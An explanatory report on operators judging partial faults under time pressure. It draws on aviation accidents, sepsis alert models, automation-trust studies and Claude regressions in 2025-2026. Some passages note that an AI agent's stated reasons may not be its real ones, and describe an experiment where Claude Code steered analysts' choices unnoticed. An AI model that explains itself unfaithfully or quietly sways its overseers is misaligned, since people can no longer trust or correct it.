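The time left depends on the action, because each action has its own time budget. The operator needs a rough estimate at the start to know how many of the other questions there is time to ask. A careful estimate comes last because it depends on how fast the fault is growing.

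When time is short, finding the cause of a fault can usually be left until later. Mission control let Apollo 11 land without knowing why the computer was overloaded. Any other question can also usually be left if its answer would not change the decision. Inagaki describes airliners that delay the fire bell during takeoff. Even if the sensors have detected an engine fire, the bell does not sound until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1. The crew will normally take off anyway beyond V1, so the bell would only distract them.

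When a pause would cause little disruption, the operator can pause first and check afterwards whether the signal is real. Pausing without knowing what the fault affects is riskier, because stopping the system can also do damage.

### Alarms that people stop believing

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means doing other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late, check first or do nothing. Misses reduce reliance, so people watch the raw data themselves and neglect their other tasks. When an alarm almost never misses, people stop watching the data and nobody catches the rare miss.

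*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from earlier experiments and found that people obeyed alarms without checking (compliance) more often when a larger share of the alarms were true, with a regression slope of 0.74. The slope for trusting silence (reliance) was 0.89. People also checked for themselves more often when the automation did badly, and they seemed to react more strongly to misses than to false alarms, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The effects of the two kinds of error can overlap, however, as Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

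Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. In Schuler's experiments, people looked for threats in images while doing a separate tracking task, and they accepted some loss of accuracy on the threats so they could attend more to the tracking. A nurse faces a similar choice with sepsis alerts. The model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gave six false alerts for every true one at the threshold its developers chose, and it still missed 38% of sepsis cases. A nurse who learns to discount its alerts has understood the odds correctly but will sometimes be wrong about a very sick patient.

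The best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help people comes from Wickens and Dixon, who in 2007 compiled 35 comparisons from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses problems. On average, people did worse with the aid than without it once its reliability fell below about 70%. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they depended on the aid more. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, from the same period, puts the figure at around 75% and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that point even though they would do better to ignore it.

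The 70% figure is now mainly of historical interest. It averages over laboratory tasks that people could do alone with varying success, but an aid that is right 80% of the time is no use to somebody who is right 95% of the time without it. It also treats reliability as fixed, whereas an operator facing a partial fault needs to know what happens when reliability changes during use.

### When reliability changes during use

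Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose a chess move, saw an AI's advice, and then chose a final move. For one group, the share of correct advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 positions. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five positions, almost exactly the accuracy of the advice, and then recovered to 33% over the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so their own skill was intact. Only 4 of the 48 people whom Liu could score individually got back to 90% of their earlier performance.

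Wrong advice can mislead experts too, though less easily than non-experts. In another dataset that Liu reanalysed, people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology were right 51% of the time on five cases before seeing wrong advice and 44% afterwards. Non-experts judging art fell from 51% to 34%. The non-experts who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right, so general distrust is a poor substitute for recognising which advice is wrong.

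*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that feedback on the right answers helped people adjust how much they relied on a language model. Even with feedback, a consistently unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time when they had been unsure of their own answer and 21% of the time when they had been very confident. In final trials without feedback, the models changed people's minds 89% of the time when they were unsure and 44% when they were confident. Many operators work without prompt feedback; for example, a wrong triage score may come to light only days later. *CRiDiT* (2026), a small trial of software that tracks users' trust, found that users hardly reacted when the system got worse.

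These experiments measured whether people followed bad advice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined when people notice that an aid has become less reliable. Sixty people checked the results of an automated system that inspected phone screens for scratches, after a training phase that showed them how reliable it normally was. In some sessions its accuracy then dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had got worse. The researchers estimated how large the drop had to be for half of them to press the button.

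| Screens checked | Drop needed if accuracy started at 75% | Drop needed if it started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 screens are extrapolations, since the largest drop tested was 10 points. After 100 screens, people needed a larger drop to report a fault in the aid that had started out better. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good record makes people treat early errors as chance. But people with the worse aid were also quicker to report a decline that hadn't happened. By the fitted curves, a typical participant with the worse aid had about a 31% chance of doing so within 100 screens, compared with 9% for the better aid. Some of their apparent sensitivity to faults therefore came from a greater readiness to report them.

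Even someone who counted errors perfectly would need time to recognise a small drop in accuracy. An aid that is 90% accurate makes three or more errors in 20 checks about a third of the time, so three errors are weak evidence that its accuracy has fallen to 85%.

### Automation surprise

An operator who notices odd behaviour may still be unable to explain it. Earl Wiener, who studied pilots of the first highly computerised airliners, reported in 1989 that they kept asking what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Sarter, Woods and Billings examined the problem in *Automation Surprises* (1997). An automation surprise occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain.

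They blame a combination of gaps in the operator's understanding of the system, often in rarely used modes, and a system that can act for a long time without new instructions and change mode by itself, while giving little feedback about either. A surprise can happen even when nothing is broken. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the digits "33" to mean 3,300 feet a minute, a descent more than three times as steep. Sometimes a part fails and the system also surprises the operator, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where one faulty sensor made software push the nose down repeatedly.

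Wiener's questions suit AI agents well. A log can show what an agent is doing. The agent will give a fluent answer if asked why, but that may not be the real reason, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence. The hardest question to answer is what the agent will do next, and that matters most for deciding whether to stop it. If nobody can predict its next few actions, it is safer to withdraw its permission to do anything irreversible while people work out why.

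### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, concluded in its 2012 final report that the displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The captain was on a rest break, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

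The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. In about a minute the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people aboard died.

With hindsight, the four questions had reassuring answers at the start. The signal was real, and the co-pilots quickly saw that they had lost their speed readings. The fault affected those readings but left the engines, the wings and the display of the aircraft's attitude working. The fault was about to clear, and there was plenty of time, because an A330 in level cruise will keep flying if the crew holds a suitable pitch and thrust. The drill for unreliable airspeed relies on this, and crews can follow it without knowing why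 the readings are wrong. The BEA looked at more than a dozen earlier cases of lost airspeed on the A330 and the similar A340 in which the crews had kept control.

This crew had to find the answers amid misleading signals. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the computer rejected airspeed readings below 60 knots as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A guidance display that shows pilots where to point the nose also kept disappearing and returning, and at times it indicated a climb.

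By then the crew faced a different fault from the one that had disconnected the autopilot. The probes had recovered, and the pilot's own inputs had caused the stall. Operators of AI systems can also create a new fault when they respond to the original one by changing the prompt, the settings and the model version in quick succession. After each change they should return to the first question, since their changes may have caused the problem they now see.

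### Startle and surprise

People often say that the co-pilots were startled, but startle is different from surprise. Startle is a reflex caused by a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang. The eyes blink and the muscles tense within a fraction of a second. The reflex is soon over, although the stress it sets off can disturb thinking for longer. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what someone expects and what they observe, and it can last until they find an explanation that fits. A bird strike may cause both. A model whose answers slowly get worse can surprise people without startling them.

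In a 2016 study, Martin, Murray, Bates and Lee tested startle in a flight simulator. Eighteen airline pilots flew approaches in cloud and had to break off the landing when they could not see the runway. On one approach, shortly before the height at which the pilots had to decide whether to land, the researchers set off a fire bell and the sound of an explosion. Roughly a third of the pilots were then slow to start the climb or handled it badly. The others coped, so startle does not always impair a pilot's response.

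Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested the effect of surprise by giving 18 airline pilots a stall, a windshear and an engine failure on takeoff in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded quickly and in much the same way when the events came as they usually did in training, but more slowly and in widely varying ways when the events were unexpected. They knew the drills, but had practised them in sessions where they knew what was coming. Sherry and Bashatah object to certification tests on the same grounds. A test pilot knows which malfunction to expect and how to respond, while a pilot on an ordinary flight expects none.

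Startle matters for a safety driver in a robotaxi but very little for an engineer reading logs. Surprise affects both, so a company that announces its drills in advance will probably overestimate how fast its staff can recognise an unexpected fault.

### A judgement from partial evidence

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, rated the warning as highly reliable, and then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The likely cause, identified later, was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellite's designers had not allowed for.

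Petrov gave his reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The staff watching the satellite images could see no launch, and ground radar showed nothing, although any missiles would still have been out of its range.

Petrov reasoned soundly. He compared what he would expect to see in a real attack with what he saw. He didn't treat five warnings from one system as five separate pieces of evidence, and he gave little weight to the lack of radar detections because the radar would have shown nothing either way. But the evidence was weak, and a small strike on command centres could not be ruled out. He later put the odds at about even.

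He was also lucky. If the reflections had looked like two hundred missiles, his best argument would have supported treating the attack as real. By his own account he was an engineer by training, and colleagues who were career soldiers might have passed the warning up. It is also uncertain how much depended on him, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation. An organisation can't count on having the right person on duty, but it can copy his reasoning by writing down beforehand what a real fault and a false alarm would each look like.

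### What is different about learned systems

Petrov's satellites and the Air France probes fed false data to machines that otherwise worked as designed. A system trained on examples can fail even when every part works and every input is correct, because conditions no longer resemble those examples. Researchers call this dataset shift.

A fault can develop too gradually for anyone using the system to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 admissions, the model missed about one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

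A language model's wrong answers are also usually as fluent as its right ones, whereas the frozen probes gave readings that disagreed with each other. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses assessed intensive-care cases with an AI early-warning tool. They judged 53% to 67% better than without the tool when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. They did badly even on cases that nurses without AI found easy, and follow-up analysis suggested that they couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad.

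Some faults occur only on certain inputs, so two users can honestly report opposite experiences. The developer's tests can also miss faults, and they often miss small declines because they include too few tasks. If a model passes 80% of tasks, and the company tests each version on its own random sample, it needs about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77% at the usual 5% significance level.

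### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from its sepsis model, a widely used product of the software company Epic, after nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, place the pause three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Before the pandemic, about 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. This rose to 11% in the second week after the first COVID-19 case, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. The nurses' reports therefore led to a pause within about two weeks of the first visible rise.

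They were right that alerts had increased, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many healthier patients, but that alone can't explain the rise. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have reached only 14%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* offers two further explanations, that the remaining patients were sicker and that dataset shift had affected the model.

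The hospital did not have to settle this before acting. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed ward, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with COVID-19. It was clear what the fault affected and that the fault was getting worse, so the hospital could act before finding the cause. Nobody knows how many patients with sepsis had their treatment delayed because no alert sounded, so it is not certain that the pause was right.

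### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic took longer to recognise the three bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, opening an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. On September 12, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from March and April 2026, when three changes made the company's coding assistant worse. This time the company began investigating in early March, soon after the first change, but the faults still lasted for weeks.

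| Fault | Began | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Likeliest next word sometimes dropped | August 26, 2025 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | 9 and 17 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted at every turn | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
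| Strict limits on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

The stray characters were among the faults that Anthropic removed fastest, probably because a Thai word in the middle of an English answer is obviously wrong in a way that a slightly worse answer is not. In 2026, as in 2025, the company at first found complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary grumbling.

The faults were also intermittent. In 2025, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too, so the routing bug affected some people much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. The bug that dropped likely words behaved differently depending on unrelated conditions, including whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, until Anthropic removed the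 workaround, believing the underlying problem was solved.

The 2026 bug deleted Claude's reasoning only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Two unrelated internal experiments hid the bug from the company's engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds of the product from the public.

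Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its final score can stay level while its work becomes more erratic. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but slowed the diagnosis. In 2026 the limits on answer length passed several weeks of testing before release. Only broader tests, run during the investigation, revealed a 3% drop, and Anthropic then withdrew the limits at once.

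Anthropic deliberately cut the default amount of reasoning. In its tests, the cut had made answers slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter, and Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff until users told it otherwise. No test could have settled whether it was, because the disagreement was about what users wanted.

Users can sometimes measure a decline that a company's tests miss. Stella Laurenzo, a user of Claude Code, analysed 6,852 of its session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before researching the problem. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account did not confirm everything in the analysis, but that the symptoms matched closely. Operators can use their own logs to count what an agent does, such as how many files it reads before it edits one, and this can reveal a change in behaviour before the results get noticeably worse.

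A list of recent changes is just as useful. When complaints jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not at first connect them with the routine traffic change it had made that day. When complaints rise suddenly, an operator can start by undoing the most recent change, if that is easy, without waiting for a diagnosis.

AI may also catch more of these faults before release. Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code that had caused the deleted reasoning, and gave them the surrounding code they needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. Anthropic already knew this code was faulty, so the test did not measure how often Opus 4.7 objects to harmless changes, and engineers will learn to ignore it if it does so often.

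## How people choose when time is short

Someone who has judged a fault correctly can still make the wrong choice about it, especially in a hurry. Many flight crews that stop a takeoff after V1 should have continued, while crews on a bad landing approach almost always continue when their rules tell them to climb away. Pilots with the same training make these opposite mistakes, so the cause is probably something about each situation rather than a general tendency to be too cautious or too bold.

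### Takeoffs rejected too late

Van Es, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, took the 135 cases of takeoffs rejected after V1 from accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008. In 90% of these cases, the crew could not stop the aircraft on the runway.

Partway through this period, in 1993, US regulators and the industry released a training programme to improve crews' takeoff decisions. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994) recommends that crews practise engine failures, burst tyres and nuisance alerts in a simulator, at both low and high speed. Van Es compared the cases before and after the programme's release.

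| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew should have continued | 51% | 44% |
| Crew was right to stop | 33% | 32% |
| Impossible to tell | 16% | 24% |
| Crew decided only after V1 | 83% | 89% |
| Stops for reasons other than the engines | 77% | 82% |

The share of wrong decisions fell from 32 in 63 cases before the programme to 32 in 72 after it, a difference well within the range of chance. The share of right decisions did not rise. Excluding the unclear cases, the crew was wrong 60% of the time before the programme and 58% after.

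These figures do not mean that pilots get half of their late decisions wrong, because a late stop entered the sample only if it led to an accident or serious incident. That probably explains much of the 90%. Strauch (1990), in *Factors Affecting Pilot Decision-Making in Rejected Takeoffs*, notes that most high-speed stops end without incident. The sample also leaves out crews who continued past V1 with a fault, so it includes needless stops but no cases where a crew should have stopped and didn't. Pilots reject more than 5,000 of every 10 million takeoffs (about one in 1,800), and fewer than 3 of those 5,000 ended up in the sample.

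The accident rate fell by 25% after 1993, but van Es does not credit the training alone. Engines, tyres and maintenance may have improved, and most newer aircraft suppress minor warnings at high speed, so crews had fewer reasons to stop. Makers of smaller aircraft may not have promoted the programme. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in ten. Needless stops also did not become a clearly smaller share of the total, as they should have if better judgement had caused the fall.

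The large share of stops unrelated to engines suggests why pilots find the decision hard. A crew with a failed engine can check the instruments, compare the speed with V1 and apply a rule. With other faults, the crew must judge whether the aircraft is unsafe to fly, and pilots have little guidance on what an unsafe aircraft feels like. On one takeoff from Frankfurt, a tyre burst. The captain heard a loud bang, felt severe vibration and rejected the takeoff well above V1. He managed to stop on the runway, and said later that he had never experienced such vibration and could not have imagined it. According to van Es, simulator sessions still consist mostly of engine failures, so many pilots first experience a burst tyre in a real aircraft.

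### How long a reaction takes

In 1970 the airline Qantas tested pilots in a simulator without telling them that an engine would fail just before V1. In 86% of trials somebody called out the failure within two seconds. The pilot then took less than two seconds to react in 65% of trials, between two and four in 18%, and more than four in 17%. Much of the delay came after people had noticed the failure.

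Harris and Khan, of Cranfield University, later had experienced airline pilots abort takeoffs at various speeds in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded faster as speed increased, but their average response slowed again as the aircraft approached V1, which was 141 knots. Perhaps they had begun to check whether they could still stop, which would have delayed them when delay was most dangerous.

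Pilots in simulators expect trouble, so real crews might be slower. Van Es lists times from five accidents. The crews took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising the problem, and three of the five took at least 3 seconds.

An aircraft taking off gains 9 to 18 knots in three seconds, so a crew whose engine fails 10 knots below V1 reaches V1 in roughly two to three seconds. If V1 is 141 knots and the pilot starts braking three seconds after reaching it, the aircraft is moving at 150 to 159 knots, and the brakes have to absorb 13% to 27% more energy than at V1. OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews, says a crew that begins to stop two seconds after V1 on a runway with no length to spare will leave the far end at 50 to 70 knots.

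In most of the late stops, the crew decided to stop only after V1, so slow reactions cannot explain them all. But those cases would include any pilot who noticed a problem just before V1 and thought about it for three seconds, so the records do not separate slow thinkers from pilots who knowingly broke the rule.

### Landings that crews should have abandoned

Airlines require an approach to be stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway. The aircraft must be lined up, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and wheels in position. If it is not, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

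Flight crews rarely abandon a landing when the approach is unstable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 approaches are unstable, and crews continue to land in about 388 of them.

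On March 5, 2000, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 approached Burbank, California, too high and much too fast. Automatic warnings sounded about the steep descent, but the captain continued. The plane touched down at about 182 knots, more than 40 above the target speed, and ran through a fence onto a city street. Nobody died. The captain told investigators he had known the approach was outside the airline's limits.

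Most of the 388 crews land without trouble, however, so a 97% rate of breaking the rule does not mean a 97% rate of missed stops. The rule is cautious, and a go-around has its own risks. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts* found that unstable approaches contributed to 26% of approach and landing accidents from 2016 to 2020. That is far above the 4% of approaches that are unstable, but most of these accidents still had other causes. A Foundation study of aircraft leaving the runway, which Aviation Week's *Checklist* summarises, concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of these events. In just over half of the landing cases, the approach was fully stable and the problem arose only during the landing itself, so a crew following the stability rule perfectly would have had no reason to go around until the last few seconds.

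The Foundation's project proposed relaxing the rule. William Curtis, who helped lead the project, explained in Premium on Safety (2020) that a crew slightly outside the limits could continue if it reasonably expected to be within them by the next checkpoint. The argument is that pilots will obey a rule they find realistic, and this may well be right, since a rule that 97% of crews ignore protects few people. But a crew in trouble is also likely to believe it will soon be stable, so no crew should be allowed past the last checkpoint while still outside the limits.

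Plan continuation is psychologists' term for the habit of sticking to a plan after the situation has changed enough to justify another. Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, and two colleagues analysed decision errors in 37 airline accidents that US investigators had linked to crew performance. About three-quarters of the errors in choosing what to do were of this type. Orasanu argued that the signs of trouble were often ambiguous and built up slowly, so there was no single moment when the crew had to make a new decision, while schedules and passengers gave them reasons to carry on.

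Key Dismukes, also of NASA, found the same habit when he and two colleagues re-examined 19 US airline accidents in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007). They warned against treating these crews as unusually careless, because many other crews do the same thing in similar conditions and land safely. Accident records, like van Es's sample, omit those flights. The Foundation's figures include them, so they are better evidence of how common the habit is, though not of how often it does harm.

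### Choosing by recognition

Gary Klein, an American psychologist, studied how experienced people choose when they have no time to compare options. In the 1980s he and two colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions at difficult fires. In about four-fifths of the decisions, the commander recognised the fire as a familiar type and a response came to mind with it, so the commander did not weigh alternatives. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

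When people recognise a type of situation, they know which signs to watch, what should happen next, what they can achieve and what usually works. If they have a moment, they imagine carrying out the usual response. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the response or consider another, and they act on the first one that seems workable. If events then differ from what they expected, they reconsider what type of situation they are in.

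Both of the pilots' errors could come from recognising a situation quickly but wrongly. A captain might stop because a loud bang and violent shaking resemble an aircraft breaking up, or land from an approach that is 15 knots too fast because it resembles dozens of earlier ones that ended well.

Klein's evidence comes from people describing their decisions afterwards, when they may remember a tidier process than the real one. It shows how they chose, but not how often they chose well. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had plenty of chances to learn them from prompt feedback. Fighting house fires largely meets both conditions, but working with an AI model that its developer replaces every few months meets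 them poorly, because what an engineer has learned about the old version's mistakes may not apply to the new one.

### What tips the choice

Late takeoff stops and continued bad approaches differ in at least four ways that could decide which error people make.

| | Late rejected takeoff | Continued bad approach |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of trouble | Often sudden, such as a bang or vibration | Usually gradual, such as excess speed |
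| Effort already spent | Seconds | The whole flight |
| Social cost of stopping | Low, as a bang is easy to explain | Higher, with a delay and perhaps a report |
| What feels safe | Staying on the ground | Getting onto the ground |

All four factors would lead people to stop a takeoff and continue an approach, so the evidence from takeoffs and approaches cannot show which of them matters. A few other cases and experiments separate their effects.

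How vivid a fault is clearly affects what people choose. The US Airways captain at Philadelphia continued when the takeoff speeds silently disappeared, although he could still have stopped easily. The Kalitta captain at Brussels heard a loud bang and stopped, although the plane had passed V1, the latest speed at which a crew should decide to stop. But a vivid warning is not always enough, since the Burbank crew heard their warning and landed anyway.

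Evidence is mixed on whether people persist because of the money or effort they have already spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running a company that was deciding whether to fund an aircraft when a rival already sold a better one. If the company had already spent most of the money, 85% would finish the project, but only 17% would start it if nothing had been spent. These people were under no time pressure and had nothing to lose. Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) put pilots in a simulator where the weather worsened either early or late in the flight. The early group pressed on further, although the late group had more effort to waste by turning back. The early group also judged the weather more favourably, so the pilots' errors seem to have come more from misreading the conditions than from reluctance to waste the trip.

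Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared weather radar with the tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth. Pilots were more likely to fly through a storm when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. The effect of lateness suggests that outside pressure affects the decision. The other two effects may reflect sound judgment. Near the airport little of the flight remains, so pilots need a stronger reason to turn back, and another aircraft's safe passage is real evidence about the storm.

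How people describe the choice to themselves also affects whether stopping feels safe. O'Hare and Smitheram (1995) described the same flight into worsening weather to pilots in terms of what they stood to either gain or lose. Those who thought in terms of losses were more willing to continue. An engineer who sees a rollback as losing a week's work may therefore delay it longer than one who sees it as keeping customers' data safe.

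The evidence is strongest that vividness and the sense of which option is safe influence these choices. Social pressure plausibly does too, but it is doubtful that effort already spent causes pilots' errors. If the same holds for AI, companies will be too quick to withdraw a model after one spectacular failure and too slow to withdraw one whose answers get slightly worse each week. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

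### AI advice under time pressure

An operator deciding about a fault may also be looking at advice from an AI system, possibly the faulty one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model that was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many others. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

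| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on AI (0 = kept own estimate, 1 = adopted the AI's) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements that changed to match a wrong AI | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI helped on average, with or without the countdown. With the countdown, people relied on it slightly more. Wrong advice replaced right answers no more often, but the resulting mistakes were larger.

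There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the difference in size may be due to chance. Some of these people might also have changed their answers without advice, because they were looking at a hard image again after two weeks. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists are usually rushed by a pile of cases rather than a countdown.

Earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether hurried people follow AI more or less, and the order of events may explain why. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. When people saw the AI's prediction first, those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. When people made their own decision first, those with more time were more willing to abandon it for the AI's advice. Hurried people seem to stay with whichever answer came first. *From 911 to Hospital*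 (2026), an overview of AI for ambulance and emergency services, concludes that people rely more on AI when they have had little time to look for themselves. A hurried engineer who reads an agent's explanation of a fault before opening the logs is therefore more likely to stick with that explanation.

Mastrianni and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 35 emergency doctors and other providers decided within a time limit whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, and took no longer, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary without a recommendation brought no clear improvement. Because every participant had a time limit, the experiment shows that AI can help people in a hurry but not how time pressure changed their use of it. The researchers also chose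 the error rate. Advice that is occasionally wrong can still be useful overall, but a system with a partial fault may be wrong in most cases of one kind.

Caring more about the outcome only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, though this increase was not statistically significant. In contrast, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that money made people more willing to override the AI, and so more accurate. But AI advice sharply reduced how often people withheld judgement, whatever the stakes. That matters for a go/no-go decision because someone who admits to not knowing whether a fault is serious has a good reason to pause the system and find out.

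People can also keep following a faulty system when they have plenty of time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Although the physicians learned the result after every patient, they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, but the correct rating for both was 50.

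Following the label was sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients, but they did not correct themselves after seeing sixty results. They mostly gave the drug to patients for whom the AI predicted it would work, saw many of them recover, and seldom checked how such patients did without it. An operator who reviews only the cases an AI flags can miss a fault in the same way.

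Good experiences with an aid may also shape later choices. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people judge the movements of ships using a machine-learning aid. Participants first had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When they could choose freely, they did less of both, but still did better than without the aid. This is a promising way to teach people to use an aid that works, but it leaves open what they would do if the aid developed a fault. A habit of collecting evidence should help them notice the fault, though being used to relying on the aid might delay them.

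An AI agent can sway people's choices even when it makes no mistake. In an Anthropic experiment, described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, 50 professional analysts were asked to carry out a statistical study with Claude Code. At four points they chose between two defensible methods, and a coin toss determined which one the agent argued for. The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Those who had already stated the opposite view changed their minds in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments as reasons for their choice, and only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

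Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and the analysts who used it worked faster and made fewer serious errors. Both methods were reasonable, so the experiment did not test whether the analysts would have rejected bad advice. But deciding whether to keep running a partly faulty system is often also a choice between reasonable options, so an operator who asks an agent for its opinion may adopt that opinion without noticing.

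### When users interrupt an agent

Records of real use avoid the artificiality of these experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. But experienced users also required approval less often. Newer users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

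Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They have little time to step in, too, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% run for more than 45 minutes. Other possible explanations are that experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction, and that people who approve every step have less need to interrupt.

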